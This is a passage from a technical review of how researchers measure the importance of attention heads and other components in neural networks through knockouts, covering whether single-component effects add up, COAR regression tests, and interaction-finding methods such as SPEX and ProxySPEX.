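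The average is imprecise. If it comes from three random draws, as most of the paper's averages do, its standard error is about 3.3 points. The tail may also be specific to GSM8K, since removing random heads lowered MMLU by only 0.2 points and raised Arithmetic by 0.9. A GSM8K solution is many tokens long, and one error can make it wrong, so slight damage anywhere in the model could lower GSM8K scores before scores on the other benchmarks.

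*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) provides stronger evidence of a tail. Mishra ranked the heads of four small models by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions of its own reasoning text, then removed heads cumulatively, starting with the lowest-ranked. GSM8K accuracy had halved by the time 12% to 15% of the heads were gone. In one model, that meant the 40 lowest-ranked of 336 heads. If only a handful of heads mattered, removing those 40 should have barely changed accuracy.

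The top heads are necessary for the task but not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads and removed most of the others, and the model performed poorly.

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) blocked image information, one head at a time, in models that name the main object in a picture. In 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the answer's score, so knocking out heads singly revealed almost nothing. They then ranked the heads using group knockouts. Starting with every head blocked, they restored the highest-ranked heads until the score reached 80% of normal. Starting from the intact model, they blocked the highest-ranked heads until the score fell below 20%. Many more heads had to be blocked than restored, and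 the gap grew with model size. A small set of heads was enough to carry the information, but other heads could also carry it when that set was blocked.

### When no single head changes the answer

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, measured how often a group of heads has an effect that no single head in it has alone. They showed models pictures of familiar objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object usually is. For the pictures where the model answered correctly from memory, they removed heads that seemed to support that answer and counted how often the model switched to the colour in the picture.

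| | Qwen-VL 7B | PaliGemma 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 212 | 121 |
| Heads in the group | 21 | 8 |
| Answers that switch with the group off | 68.4% | 95.9% |
| Answers that switch with the strongest head off | 9.4% | 58.7% |
| Share of the group's switches that no single head can cause | 85.5% | 35.3% |

In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 of the 784 heads control most of the outcomes, but a sparse search that scored the model on these answers would find only weak effects at a low mask rate.

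Even if the heads' effects added up perfectly, a yes-or-no outcome would produce some of this pattern, so the 85.5% alone doesn't show that the heads back each other up. The model answers "red" as long as red scores higher than blue. Suppose red leads by 3 points and each of the 21 heads contributes 0.2 to that lead. Removing any one head leaves red ahead by 2.8, so the answer stays the same, but removing all 21 takes away 4.2 points and switches the answer. Lietzow and colleagues report that single knockouts reduce the lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points even when the answer doesn't change, whereas removing a dormant backup would leave the lead unchanged.

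The counts fit this explanation. The percentages for Qwen-VL 7B imply that removing the whole group switched about 145 answers, and that removing a single head was enough to switch only about 21 of them. Removing L20H5 alone switched about 20 answers, and removing L23H6 alone switched about 15. Assuming that removing the whole group also switched those answers, at least 14 of the 15 for L23H6 must be among those for L20H5. We would expect this overlap if red had only a small lead in about 20 pictures, so that removing any one of several heads could switch the answer.

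Backup may still add to the effect of the threshold. Researchers could separate the two effects by adding up, for each picture, the reductions in the lead from removing each of the 21 heads alone and comparing the total with the reduction from removing all 21 together.

### How the measurement affects sparsity

The choice of score can make importance look much more concentrated than it is. Mishra tried scoring only the final answer, with the model's written reasoning still in the context. Since the reasoning usually states the answer, the model predicts the answer almost perfectly whichever head is turned off. In two models trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model, a single head accounted for 97% of the total measured importance in one and more than 99% in the other.

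That head also came first when Mishra scored the reasoning text, but the final-answer ranking ordered the other heads almost arbitrarily. In the smaller of these two models, pruning heads by the final-answer ranking gave an accuracy 27.6 points lower than pruning the same number by the reasoning-text ranking.

Which knockout appears more damaging can also depend on the score used. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) measured both accuracy at choosing the right name in a sentence and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Intact GPT-2 has an accuracy of 94.8% and a perplexity of 11.5. Removing 30% of its neurons, chosen by the size of their weights, reduced accuracy to 17.7% and raised perplexity to 74.6. Removing 30% of its heads at random reduced accuracy less, to 36.4%, but raised perplexity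 more, to 140.1.

The size of the components matters too. One of Mishra's models has 250,880 neurons, and the median effect of removing one was about a quarter of the smallest effect the experiment could distinguish from rounding error. When Mishra ranked the neurons separately on two halves of the data, the rankings had a correlation of only 0.06, compared with 0.78 for groups of 100 neurons. A search over neurons would therefore work better if it switched them off in fixed groups of about 100, which would also reduce the number of unknowns to about 2,500.

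Mishra also reports that removing a group of 100 neurons usually made predictions worse, even though the effects of removing each neuron alone always summed to an apparent improvement. Mishra attributes this to neurons cancelling each other out. But when most of the individual effects are smaller than the rounding error, a slight bias in the rounding could produce the same result, so this is weak evidence against additivity.

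Finally, the damage depends on what replaces the component's output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two causes of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried. Spoofing happens when the replacement misleads the rest of the network, for example by resembling the output for a different input. To reduce spoofing, they replace the output with the constant a* that minimises

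average over inputs x of L(M(x, a), M(x)),

where M(x) is the intact model's prediction, M(x, a) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, and a mixture cannot do better than the best constant in it.

Li and Janson compared the methods on the name task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as replacing its output with zeros and 33.0% as much as replacing it with its average. Most of the damage from zeroing a typical component therefore came from spoofing.

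For the top maths heads in Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, replacing their outputs with averages does about nine-tenths as much damage as zeroing them on GSM8K (36.3 points against 40.6) and Arithmetic (55.4 against 60.2). Both tests used heads chosen by a search with zeroing, so they don't show whether a search with averages would choose the same ones.

If Llama's other heads resemble typical components of GPT-2, zeroing exaggerates the importance of heads in the tail much more than that of heads at the top of the list. Spoofing could then account for part of the 6.0-point loss from random heads and part of the damage in Mishra's pruning experiment, which ranked heads by replacing their outputs with averages but pruned them by setting their outputs to zero. Repeating both experiments with averages throughout would show how much of the tail remains.

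## Tests of whether added-up effects predict unseen knockouts

A direct way to test additivity is to fit a linear model to the scores from some random masks, then use it to predict the scores from held-out masks. In published tests, linear models predict about half of the variation in scores between masks for image networks, and 44% to 92% for parts of language models. But a linear model can predict well even when removing any single component does almost no damage, so good predictions don't show that the damage from removing components one at a time adds up.

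### Why prediction is harder than finding important heads

Bair and colleagues support the linear approximation by showing that removing their top five heads does a lot of damage. This tests only one mask, which the search chose because it was damaging, and one dominant head can account for most of the drop. Predicting scores under new random masks is a harder test, because the regression has to estimate the sizes of the effects as well as identify the largest ones. It also has to predict when a mask will do little damage.

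The two heads that read the numbers in Llama 3.1 8B would pass the first test, because random masks find both. They would fail the second, because the drops in GSM8K accuracy from removing each head alone add up to an estimated 56 points or more, while Bair and colleagues report that removing both lowers accuracy by only 35 points.

The prediction test gives little weight to rare combinations, so it can overlook a model's errors on them. In the earlier example with one serial pair and one backup pair, a linear model explained 97% of the variance at a mask rate of 2% but almost completely missed the backups.

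### How COAR works

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, set up this test for neural network components. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), explains a network's output on one example at a time, such as one photograph. Let f(z, S) be the output on example z with the set S ablated. A component attribution is a list of numbers w_i and an intercept b, chosen so that

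f(z, S) ≈ b + (sum of w_i over the components still switched on).

Ablating S removes its members' terms from the sum, so the predicted damage is the sum of w_i over S.

To estimate w and b, Shah and colleagues draw many random sets, each containing the same fraction of the components. For each set, they zero the weights of its components and run the network on z. They then choose the w and b that minimise the total squared error of the predictions. Because every set contains the same number of components, adding a constant to every w_i and lowering b to match changes none of the predictions. The regression therefore determines how the components compare with each other, but not the absolute damage from removing each one.

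The output is the correct-class margin, the network's raw score for the right answer minus its highest score for any wrong answer. A positive margin means the network is right. Unlike accuracy on one example, which is either 0 or 1, the margin shows small losses of confidence.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge an "evident misspecification" in using a linear model, since a network's components interact in highly non-linear ways, and they say it isn't obvious in advance why such a model should predict well. They tested it on three image classifiers, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand categories.

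| Network | Type of component | Components | Mask rate | Masks | Masks per component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | convolutional filter | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 | 22 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | convolutional filter | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 | 4.4 |
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet | row of a weight matrix | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 | 2.4 |

They then drew new masks and measured the correlation between the predicted and actual margins, separately for each picture. The average correlation was 0.74 for ResNet-18 at a mask rate of 10%, and 0.65 for ResNet-50 at 5%. Squaring these figures gives the share of variance explained, which is about 55% and 42%. (This is approximate, because the square of an average is not the average of the squares. A correlation also ignores errors in the overall scale of the predictions.)

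### What the other half contains

The unexplained variance isn't all due to interactions. Some of it is estimation error, because the regression has only a limited number of masks from which to estimate thousands of effects. For ordinary least squares with N components and M masks, the size of this error is easy to approximate. If the best possible linear model explains a share V of the variance, the squared correlation on new masks will be about

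V² / (V + (1 − V) × N/(M − N)).

The table gives the values of V that this formula implies for the reported correlations. It includes GPT-2 and Phi-2, the two language models that Shah and colleagues tested in an appendix.

| Network | Masks per component | Correlation | Variance explained | V, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 22 | 0.74 | 55% | 57% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.4 | 0.65 | 42% | 53% |
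| GPT-2 | 3.1 | 0.85 | 72% | 81% |
| Phi-2 | 1.8 | 0.66 | 44% | 69% |

On these estimates, more masks would barely help with ResNet-18, but Phi-2's poor result may be due as much to a shortage of masks as to interactions. In a separate experiment, Shah and colleagues fitted the ResNet-18 model with a fifth of the masks, and the correlation fell from 0.70 to 0.65, close to the fall of 0.06 or 0.07 that the formula predicts. The estimates would be less accurate if the regression included a penalty. The stated objective has none, but the solver is called fast-l1, so there may have been one.

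The margin is another source of error. As a mask weakens the network, a different wrong answer can become the highest-scoring one, which puts a kink in the margin even if every raw score is perfectly additive. Shah and colleagues also tested a one-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10 and found a correlation of 0.85. If "one-layer" means one hidden layer, each neuron contributes a fixed amount to each raw score, so the neurons don't interact. The unexplained 28% of the variance would then have to come from the kinks and from estimation error.

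### Regression against summed single knockouts

The obvious alternative to the regression is to remove components one at a time and add up the damage, which Shah and colleagues call leave-one-out. On ResNet-50 at a mask rate of 5%, leave-one-out predictions had a correlation of 0.34 with the actual margins, compared with 0.65 for the regression. A correlation of 0.34 explains about 12% of the variance. Three gradient-based methods that take less compute did worse still.

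With enough masks, the regression must predict at least as well as leave-one-out, because it finds the best list of fixed effects for that mask rate and leave-one-out is another such list. The size of the gap is more informative. If damages were additive, the two lists would agree and both would predict almost perfectly, so a correlation of 0.34 is strong evidence that single damages in this network are not additive. Rounding may account for part of the gap, since removing one filter out of 22,720 barely changes the margin and Shah and colleagues mention using half-precision arithmetic.

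The two methods differ because a single knockout measures a component's effect with everything else intact, while the regression averages its effect over many combinations of other components being on or off. When each mask turns off 5% of ResNet-50's filters, about 1,136 are off at once.

Suppose ten filters detect the same pattern and any nine are enough for the network. Each missing filter beyond the first adds 5 points of damage. Removing any one filter does nothing, so adding up leave-one-out effects predicts no damage from any combination. If each mask instead removes each filter with probability 0.1, at least one of the other nine is missing 61% of the time. Only then does removing a given filter add damage, so its regression coefficient is 5 × 0.61, or about 3.1 points. These coefficients explain 79% of the variance in damage.

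A good fit on held-out masks supports only the claim that some list of fixed effects, added up, predicts the results of typical masks, which is weaker than the additivity assumption.

The head searches offer weak evidence of the same advantage. Knocking out the five heads that Bair and colleagues found with 300 masks lowered GSM8K accuracy by 52.4 points on average, compared with 47.9 points for the five most damaging heads in 1,024 single knockouts. The evidence is weak because the single-knockout search was not repeated on other questions, and another 300-mask run in the same paper found heads that lowered accuracy by 41.1 points.

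Even a mediocre predictor can be good enough for finding components. To stop ResNet-50 from recognizing chain-link fences, Shah and colleagues estimated each filter's coefficients for ten pictures of fences and 50 random pictures. For each filter, they divided the difference between its two average coefficients by the standard error of that difference, then removed the eight filters with the highest results. Accuracy on fences fell from 66% to 20%, while overall accuracy hardly changed. The method found filters that matter for fences, even though the same kind of coefficients leave more than half of the variance in the margins unexplained.

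### Changing the mask rate

The fitted coefficients depend on the mask rate, as the earlier formula for β_i implies, so coefficients fitted at one rate should predict less accurately at another. For ResNet-18, the correlation fell from 0.74 at the 10% rate used for fitting to 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%. Shah and colleagues also fitted ResNet-50 at both 5% and 10%. The 5% coefficients predicted better at low mask rates, and the 10% coefficients predicted better at high ones. Shah and colleagues suggest that a linear model may not be flexible enough and propose trying decision trees or kernel methods.

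GPT-2 doesn't follow this pattern. Shah and colleagues fitted its coefficients at a mask rate of 2.5%, but the correlation was highest at 1%, where it was 0.89, compared with 0.85 at 2.5% and 0.83 at 5%. This makes sense if the coefficients change little between these rates, because interactions matter less when masks are smaller. The variance from individual effects grows roughly in proportion to the mask rate, while the variance from pair interactions grows with its square.

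Weakening components instead of removing them allows much larger masks. When Shah and colleagues halved the activations of ResNet-18's filters instead of zeroing them, the correlation stayed above 0.75 at most mask rates from 1% to 40%. The coefficients fitted with halving were similar to those fitted with zeroing and could also predict the effects of zeroing.

Halving the strength of heads instead of zeroing them might help with backups. In Gong and colleagues' formula for a backup pair, q + (1 − q)a, halving both heads reduces the output from 1 to 0.75. If losing both heads causes a 40-point drop, halving both would cause a drop of about 10 points. With 40% of heads halved at a time, each head in the pair would have a coefficient of 4 points, compared with 0.8 when 2% are zeroed. Nobody seems to have tried this on language-model heads, and the many other weakened heads would add noise.

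### Tests on language models

For GPT-2, Shah and colleagues used 1,000 short stories from the TinyStories collection and averaged the margin over every token in a story. For Microsoft's small language model Phi-2, they used 500 yes-or-no reading questions from BoolQ. The GPT-2 components were 64,512 individual weight vectors, and the Phi-2 components were 55,552 blocks of ten. At 5%, the correlation for Phi-2 fell to 0.58.

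These components are much smaller than attention heads. Each head's output in this version of GPT-2 has 64 dimensions, so a random mask covering 2.5% of the weight vectors typically disables one or two dimensions per head. This slightly weakens nearly every head instead of removing a few completely. Given how well halving worked on ResNet-18, the damage from such masks may well be more additive than the damage from removing whole heads.

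Few held-out tests on language-model components have appeared since. The clearest from 2025 or 2026 comes from Kim and colleagues, who studied how attention heads carry information from a picture to the text in ten vision-language models. For each of 200 pictures, they drew 10,000 masks, fitted a linear model to 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%. The linear model predicted the vision-language model's raw score for the object's name, rescaled to 1 for the intact model and 0 when image information was blocked in every head. It explained between 77% and 92% of the variance on the held-out masks.

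Each mask covered 75% of the heads. Removing that many entirely would break a language model, but Kim and colleagues blocked only the image information, replacing the image's keys and values (the vectors that a head reads from it) with averages from other pictures. The heads could still process text. This narrower intervention allows dense masks, which reveal heads that can substitute for each other, because a head's substitutes are usually masked too. In their tests, mask rates above 50% identified the important heads more efficiently than lower rates.

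In each of the four model families, the smallest model had the best fit. For InternVL2.5, for example, the fit was 92% for the 1B version and 77% for the 8B version. Stronger interactions in larger models could explain this, but larger models also have more heads whose effects must be estimated from the same 8,000 training masks.

Effects do not add up over the full range from a fully blocked model to an intact one, even though a linear model fits well at 75%. If they did, restoring a set of heads to a fully blocked model would raise the score by as much as blocking the same set in the intact model would lower it. A set that restored 80% of the score would leave 20% when blocked. But in the experiment described earlier, lowering the score by blocking took many more heads than raising it by restoring.

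Other recent work checks different things:

- Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, estimate from a single run how strongly each component influences later ones. In Pythia-6.9B, the ranking of these estimates within each layer agreed well with the damage from 156 knockouts (rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.90). Each knockout cut off only one component, so the experiment doesn't test whether effects add up.
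- *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) adds up scores for individual heads but does not assume that the total equals their joint effect, and measures the joint knockout separately.
- Butler and colleagues report held-out fits for masked inputs, but they judge their attention-head results by the model's accuracy after pruning.

### What a test on the head searches would need

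The COAR experiments test whether a good linear model exists, but not whether a few random masks can find it. The main experiments all used more masks than components. The one exception was a check on ResNet-50, where Shah and colleagues cut the number of masks to 20,000 for 22,720 filters, or 0.88 masks per component. The regression still predicted better than leave-one-out, which needs more evaluations. The search for mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B used far fewer masks, about 0.1 per component.

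The scores also differ. COAR and Kim and colleagues predict a continuous score on one example, while Bair and colleagues measure accuracy over about 100 questions. Averaging over questions could make the effects more additive, because interactions with opposite signs on different questions would partly cancel. But using accuracy could make them less additive, because an answer flips only when the margin crosses zero. It is hard to predict which would matter more. Averaging also hides heads that matter for only some examples, and Kim and colleagues found that the model relies on partly different heads for pictures of different objects. Rewording the question changed the coefficients little. The cosine similarities between the lists of coefficients were 0.91 to 0.97, where 1 would mean identical proportions.

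Bair and colleagues could run a rough version of the test without new evaluations by fitting the regression to 200 of their 300 masks and predicting the results for the other 100. Poor predictions could mean that the effects don't add up, or only that 200 masks are too few to estimate 1,024 effects. Telling these apart would take several thousand masks, about as many evaluations as the full greedy search they have already run.

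They would also need to leave the universal heads on. By the earlier rough estimates, the network scores close to zero on GSM8K under the few masks that remove L1H29 or L1H31, and averages about 54 points under the others, with a standard deviation of 12. These two heads would therefore account for around two-fifths of the variance in scores. A linear model could then look fairly successful just by separating the masks that broke the network from the rest.

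## Methods that estimate interactions as well as single effects

The additivity assumption treats every interaction as noise. A weaker assumption is that interactions exist but only a few are large. The unknowns then include the effects of pairs, triples and larger groups of heads as well as single heads, but most are still close to zero, so sparse recovery still applies. Two related methods, SPEX and ProxySPEX, make this weaker assumption and predict the effects of masking text better than linear models do. However, their masks remove about half of the components, which makes the methods hard to apply to a whole language model.

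### The Fourier expansion

The Möbius expansion describes damage starting from the intact model. The Fourier expansion averages over all possible masks instead. Its coefficient for a set T of components is

F(T) = average over all masks S of (−1)^{|S∩T|} D(S),

where |S∩T| is the number of members of T that the mask removes. For any T with at least one member, this is half the gap between the average damage when an even number of its members are off and the average when an odd number are off. The coefficients reproduce every damage exactly:

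D(S) = Σ_T (−1)^{|S∩T|} F(T).

Two heads a and b have only four masks, which give

F({a}) = −D({a})/2 − I(a, b)/4 and F({a, b}) = I(a, b)/4.

The table applies these formulas to a pair that contributes separately and to the backup and serial pairs from the earlier examples.

| Heads a and b | D({a}) | D({b}) | D({a, b}) | F(∅) | F({a}) | F({b}) | F({a, b}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| contribute separately | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
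| back each other up | 0 | 0 | 40 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| are both needed for one step | 30 | 30 | 30 | 22.5 | −7.5 | −7.5 | −7.5 |

Multiplying F({a}) by −2 gives the coefficient that a linear regression would find at p = 0.5, which is 10, 20 and 15 points for the three pairs. Multiplying F({a, b}) by 4 gives the interaction. With more components, larger interactions also contribute, and the general conversion is

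I(T) = (−2)^{|T|} × (sum of F over T and every larger set that contains T).

The squares of the coefficients, excluding F(∅), sum to the variance of the damage across all masks. Researchers call each square the energy of that term. The backup pair has three terms with equal energy, two of them linear, so a linear model explains two-thirds of the variance at p = 0.5.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) prefer the Fourier expansion in *SPEX* because small errors in the scores stay small in its coefficients. For the Möbius expansion, the conversion formula multiplies errors by 4 for a pair and 8 for a triple, and adds up errors from many larger sets. This is why an earlier algorithm that looked for sparsity in the Möbius expansion failed in practice.

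A function can be sparse in one expansion but not in the other. If performance drops by 40 points only when ten substitute heads are all off, the Möbius expansion has a single term. The Fourier expansion has 1,024 coefficients of about 0.04 points each, which are too small for any sparse method to find. The assumption that only a few Fourier coefficients are large can therefore hold when backup groups are small, but not when they are large.

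### SPEX

SPEX chooses its masks so that a short calculation can find the large coefficients without checking every possible set of components. It starts with eight random lists, each containing about half of the components. Each of the 256 possible selections of these lists gives one mask, in which a component's state depends on whether it appears in an odd or even number of the selected lists.

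A Fourier transform of the 256 scores gives 256 numbers, each the sum of many coefficients from the full expansion. Two coefficients fall into the same sum if they affect all 256 scores in the same way. For example, if heads a and b appear in the same lists, they are always on or off together, so F({a}) and F({b}) share a sum. If few coefficients are large, many of the sums will contain only one large coefficient.

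To find out which set T a large coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the 256 masks with the states of a fixed group of components reversed. This changes the sign of F(T) if the group contains an odd number of T's members. For example, reversing a but not b changes the sign of F({a}) and leaves F({b}) unchanged. Each reversal gives one bit of information about T, much as each knockout did in the eight-head example.

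Noise and small coefficients in the same sum can make some of the digits wrong. Kang and colleagues choose the groups using a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. The decoder always recovers T if the number of members in T plus the number of wrong digits is at most five, so it can identify a pair despite three wrong digits.

SPEX uses three independent sets of lists, so two large coefficients that share a sum in one set will probably be in different sums in another. Once SPEX identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from every sum that includes it. This can leave another large coefficient as the only one in its sum, so SPEX repeats the search until it finds no new coefficients.

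For 974 to 1,992 components, this takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 masks, where the factor of 56 counts the original masks and 55 reversals. A version with four lists instead of eight takes 2,688 masks, about half as many as the full greedy search for five heads in Llama 3.1 8B. The main obstacle is that, because of how SPEX combines the lists, each mask typically removes about half of the components, which is far too many for a whole language model.

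Such masks do much less harm to text, since a film review with half its words hidden often still shows whether the reviewer liked the film. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on reviews (Sentiment), questions about a paragraph (DROP) and questions that require several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA). They fitted each method to the same number of masks and measured the share of variance it explained on 10,000 new ones. The table compares SPEX with the better of two linear models for the shortest and longest inputs listed in each dataset.

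| Input | Parts that masks can hide | Linear model | SPEX | Average coefficients in SPEX's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, words | 8–15 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 370 |
| Sentiment, words | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 82 |
| DROP, words | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 77 |
| DROP, words | 512–1,023 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 36 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 108 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 64–127 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 73 |

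Interactions between pairs and among larger groups clearly matter for these inputs. On the shortest HotpotQA inputs, a model with every pair interaction explained 63% of the variance. Adding triples raised this to 77%, and adding groups of four raised it to 84%. SPEX's advantage is smaller for long inputs, which are closer in size to a language model's 1,024 heads. On these inputs, SPEX improved on the linear model by about 7 to 12 percentage points using tens of thousands of masks.

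*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where an interaction correctly predicted the result of a further experiment. GPT-4o mini was given an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, and it answered correctly only 8% of the time. A method that scores words separately attributed the errors to the two uses of "trolley", but replacing them with synonyms hardly helped. SPEX found a strong interaction among both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four made the errors almost disappear.

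### ProxySPEX

Butler and colleagues designed ProxySPEX to need fewer masks. It replaces the structured design with ordinary random masks, each of which again removes about half of the components, and then fits gradient-boosted trees to the scores. A decision tree predicts a score through a series of tests, such as whether head a is off. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the previous ones. Because a later test can depend on the result of an earlier one, the trees can represent interactions without a list of all possible pairs and triples.

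An exact calculation then converts the trees into Fourier coefficients, working from the leaves upwards. Where a tree splits on component i, let v₀ be the coefficient for a set S of components in the branch where i is on, and v₁ the coefficient for S in the branch where i is off. The combined coefficients are (v₀ + v₁)/2 for S and (v₀ − v₁)/2 for S with i added.

For the backup pair, a suitable tree splits first on a. If a is on, the tree predicts no damage. If a is off, the tree splits on b, predicting 40 points of damage if b is off and none if b is on. Within the branch where a is off, the split on b gives F(∅) = 20 and F({b}) = −20. Combining these with the zeros from the branch where a is on gives F(∅) = 10, F({a}) = −10, F({b}) = −10 and F({a, b}) = 10, the same as in the table.

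The trees produce far more coefficients than a person could interpret, so ProxySPEX keeps only the largest. In the tests on film reviews and image captions, about 200 were enough to predict as well as the full set of trees. ProxySPEX also re-estimates the chosen coefficients with a regression on the original scores if cross-validation shows that this improves the predictions.

On text and image inputs, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's fit with roughly a tenth as many masks. Its fit on new masks was about 15% to 25% better than the Lasso's, and ProxySPEX kept improving with more masks after the Lasso had levelled off. SPEX overtook the Lasso only with large numbers of masks. A method that allows for interactions can therefore do worse than one that ignores them when there are too few masks, even if the interactions are real.

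### The hierarchy assumption

Trees work best when a large interaction comes with large coefficients for its subsets, a structure Butler and colleagues call a hierarchy. The fitting algorithm picks each split by how much it reduces the prediction error, so it is likely to split on a head only if that head has some effect by itself or together with the heads already split on.

They measured it using the direct subset rate. For each set in a list of the largest coefficients, they removed each member in turn and found the fraction of the resulting smaller sets that were also on the list. The rate is the average of these fractions. If the list is ∅, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the first three sets score 1 and {1, 3} scores 1/2, because {1} is on the list but {3} is not. The average is 7/8.

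The rate was consistently above 80% for film reviews and image captions. Butler and colleagues calculated it from coefficients found by SPEX, which doesn't assume a hierarchy, so the high rate didn't come from an assumption in the method. But a set with one member scores 1 whenever ∅ is on the list, so a list of mostly single components will have a high rate whatever the larger interactions look like. The test also covered only inputs, not attention heads.

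When masks remove half of the components, a backup group of any size has Fourier coefficients of equal magnitude for all its subsets, as the pair in the table does. This is a mathematical reason to expect a hierarchy. Butler and colleagues showed that the trees fitted poorly in a much less natural simulation, which had ten random sets of five components and no smaller terms. The damage from each set depended only on whether an odd or an even number of its members were off, and it is hard to see why attention heads would behave like that.

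A more realistic failure occurs when each mask removes only a few heads. For mask rates p other than 0.5, the Fourier expansion replaces the signs with the factors (m − p), scaled to have a variance of 1. A backup pair's interaction coefficient is then √((1 − p)/p) times as large as the coefficient of either head alone. This ratio is 1 at p = 0.5 but 7 at p = 0.02, so a large interaction no longer implies that either head has a large effect alone.

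This would make the pair hard for a tree to find. At p = 0.5, splitting on one of the two heads explains a third of the variance the pair causes. At p = 0.02, it explains only 2%, and many irrelevant heads would appear to explain as much by chance. Only about two of 5,000 masks would remove both heads. Replacing the Lasso with trees therefore wouldn't let the usual head search find backups unless the masks also changed.

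### Attention heads in three layers at a time

Butler and colleagues made dense masks possible by restricting the search to three layers at a time. They used the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 231 multiple-choice questions on US history from MMLU. Each experiment covered the 96 heads in the first three layers, three middle layers (14 to 16, counting from one) or the last three, and left all other heads on. They scored 5,000 random masks on 120 of the questions and kept the other 111 for testing.

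Butler and colleagues wanted to prune heads while keeping accuracy high. They fitted both the Lasso and ProxySPEX to the scores, then used each fitted model to choose which 50%, 66% or 83% of the heads to keep. With the Lasso, they kept the heads with the most helpful coefficients. With ProxySPEX, they had to search for the best combination, using integer programming.

ProxySPEX's choices gave higher test accuracy than the Lasso's at all three sizes in all three groups of layers. They also beat the best of 5,000 random choices of the same size, and some pruned models scored higher than the intact one. A poster by Butler and colleagues reports nine gains of 1% to 11%. Five of them are 3% or less, or about three questions out of 111, so the gains' consistent direction is more convincing than the size of most of them.

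The poster also divides the energy in ProxySPEX's fitted models into three parts.

| Layers | Single heads | Interactions within a layer | Interactions across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | 51% | 39% | 10% |

Butler and colleagues conclude that heads in early layers contribute largely independently, while interactions matter more in later layers. However, the largest pruning gain, 11%, was in the first three layers, where interactions have the smallest share of the energy. No gain was above 3% in the last three layers, where interactions have the largest share.

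A universal head could explain both results. The first three layers include L1H29 (numbered from zero), whose removal lowers Llama 3.1 8B to chance on MMLU in Bair and colleagues' tests. If it matters as much in the instruction-tuned version, the model would score near chance under about half of the masks, whatever else they removed. The head would then account for much of the energy and make the layers look linear. The trees could split on it first and learn the other heads' effects from the masks that leave it on, whereas the Lasso has to fit one set of coefficients to both halves of the masks. Repeating the experiment with L1H29 always on would test this explanation.

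The way the experiment removes heads may also have increased the interactions within layers. After zeroing some heads, Butler and colleagues multiply the layer's remaining output by 32 divided by the number of heads still on. With 16 heads left, each one's output is doubled. The effect of a head therefore depends on how many others in its layer are off, even if the heads don't otherwise interact. This creates interactions within layers but not directly across them. The rescaling applies to all three groups, so it doesn't by itself explain why the share rises from 8% to 39%. Repeating some of the masks without it would show how much it contributes.

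### The comparison with the first-order search

Bair and colleagues argue that leaving out interactions makes their search for heads much more efficient. They searched all 1,024 heads with 300 evaluations and found five whose removal lowered GSM8K accuracy by 41.1 points. They also ran ProxySPEX with 500 evaluations on 96 preselected heads, and removing the heads it chose lowered accuracy by 41.9 points. This 0.8-point difference is far smaller than the variation between repeated searches, so the two methods performed about equally well.

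The 41.1 points are well below the 52.4 ± 3.9 that the same paper reports elsewhere for 300 masks. The drop for 100 masks is also smaller in the ProxySPEX comparison, at 34.1 points compared with 40.6 elsewhere. Bair and colleagues don't explain the gap. Since both figures are lower, a difference in the set-up, such as the questions or the mask rate, is more likely than one unlucky run. The same difference may have affected ProxySPEX too, so it would be unfair to compare its 41.9 with the 52.4.

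The comparison also gave ProxySPEX little data, a tenth of the 5,000 masks that Butler and colleagues used for 96 heads. Even the smallest number in their tests of predictions on text and images, 2n log₂ n, would be about 1,260 masks for 96 components. However, preselecting 96 heads made the search easier by excluding more than 90% of the candidates, provided the important heads were among those kept. The result shows that a linear search can do as well as ProxySPEX with few evaluations, but not that interactions are unimportant.

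The two groups also have different goals. Bair and colleagues look for a few heads whose removal does the most damage to an otherwise intact model, so masks near p = 0.02 suit them. Butler and colleagues look for heads the model can do without when up to half the heads in three layers are missing, so they need to know how heads behave when many others are off.

Suppose removing heads a and b together does 40 points of damage, removing either one alone does none, and removing head c does 10. We want to remove one head with the least damage. A linear fit at p = 0.5 gives a and b coefficients of 20 each and c a coefficient of 10, so we would remove c and lose 10 points. With a fit that includes the interaction between a and b, we would remove a or b and lose nothing.

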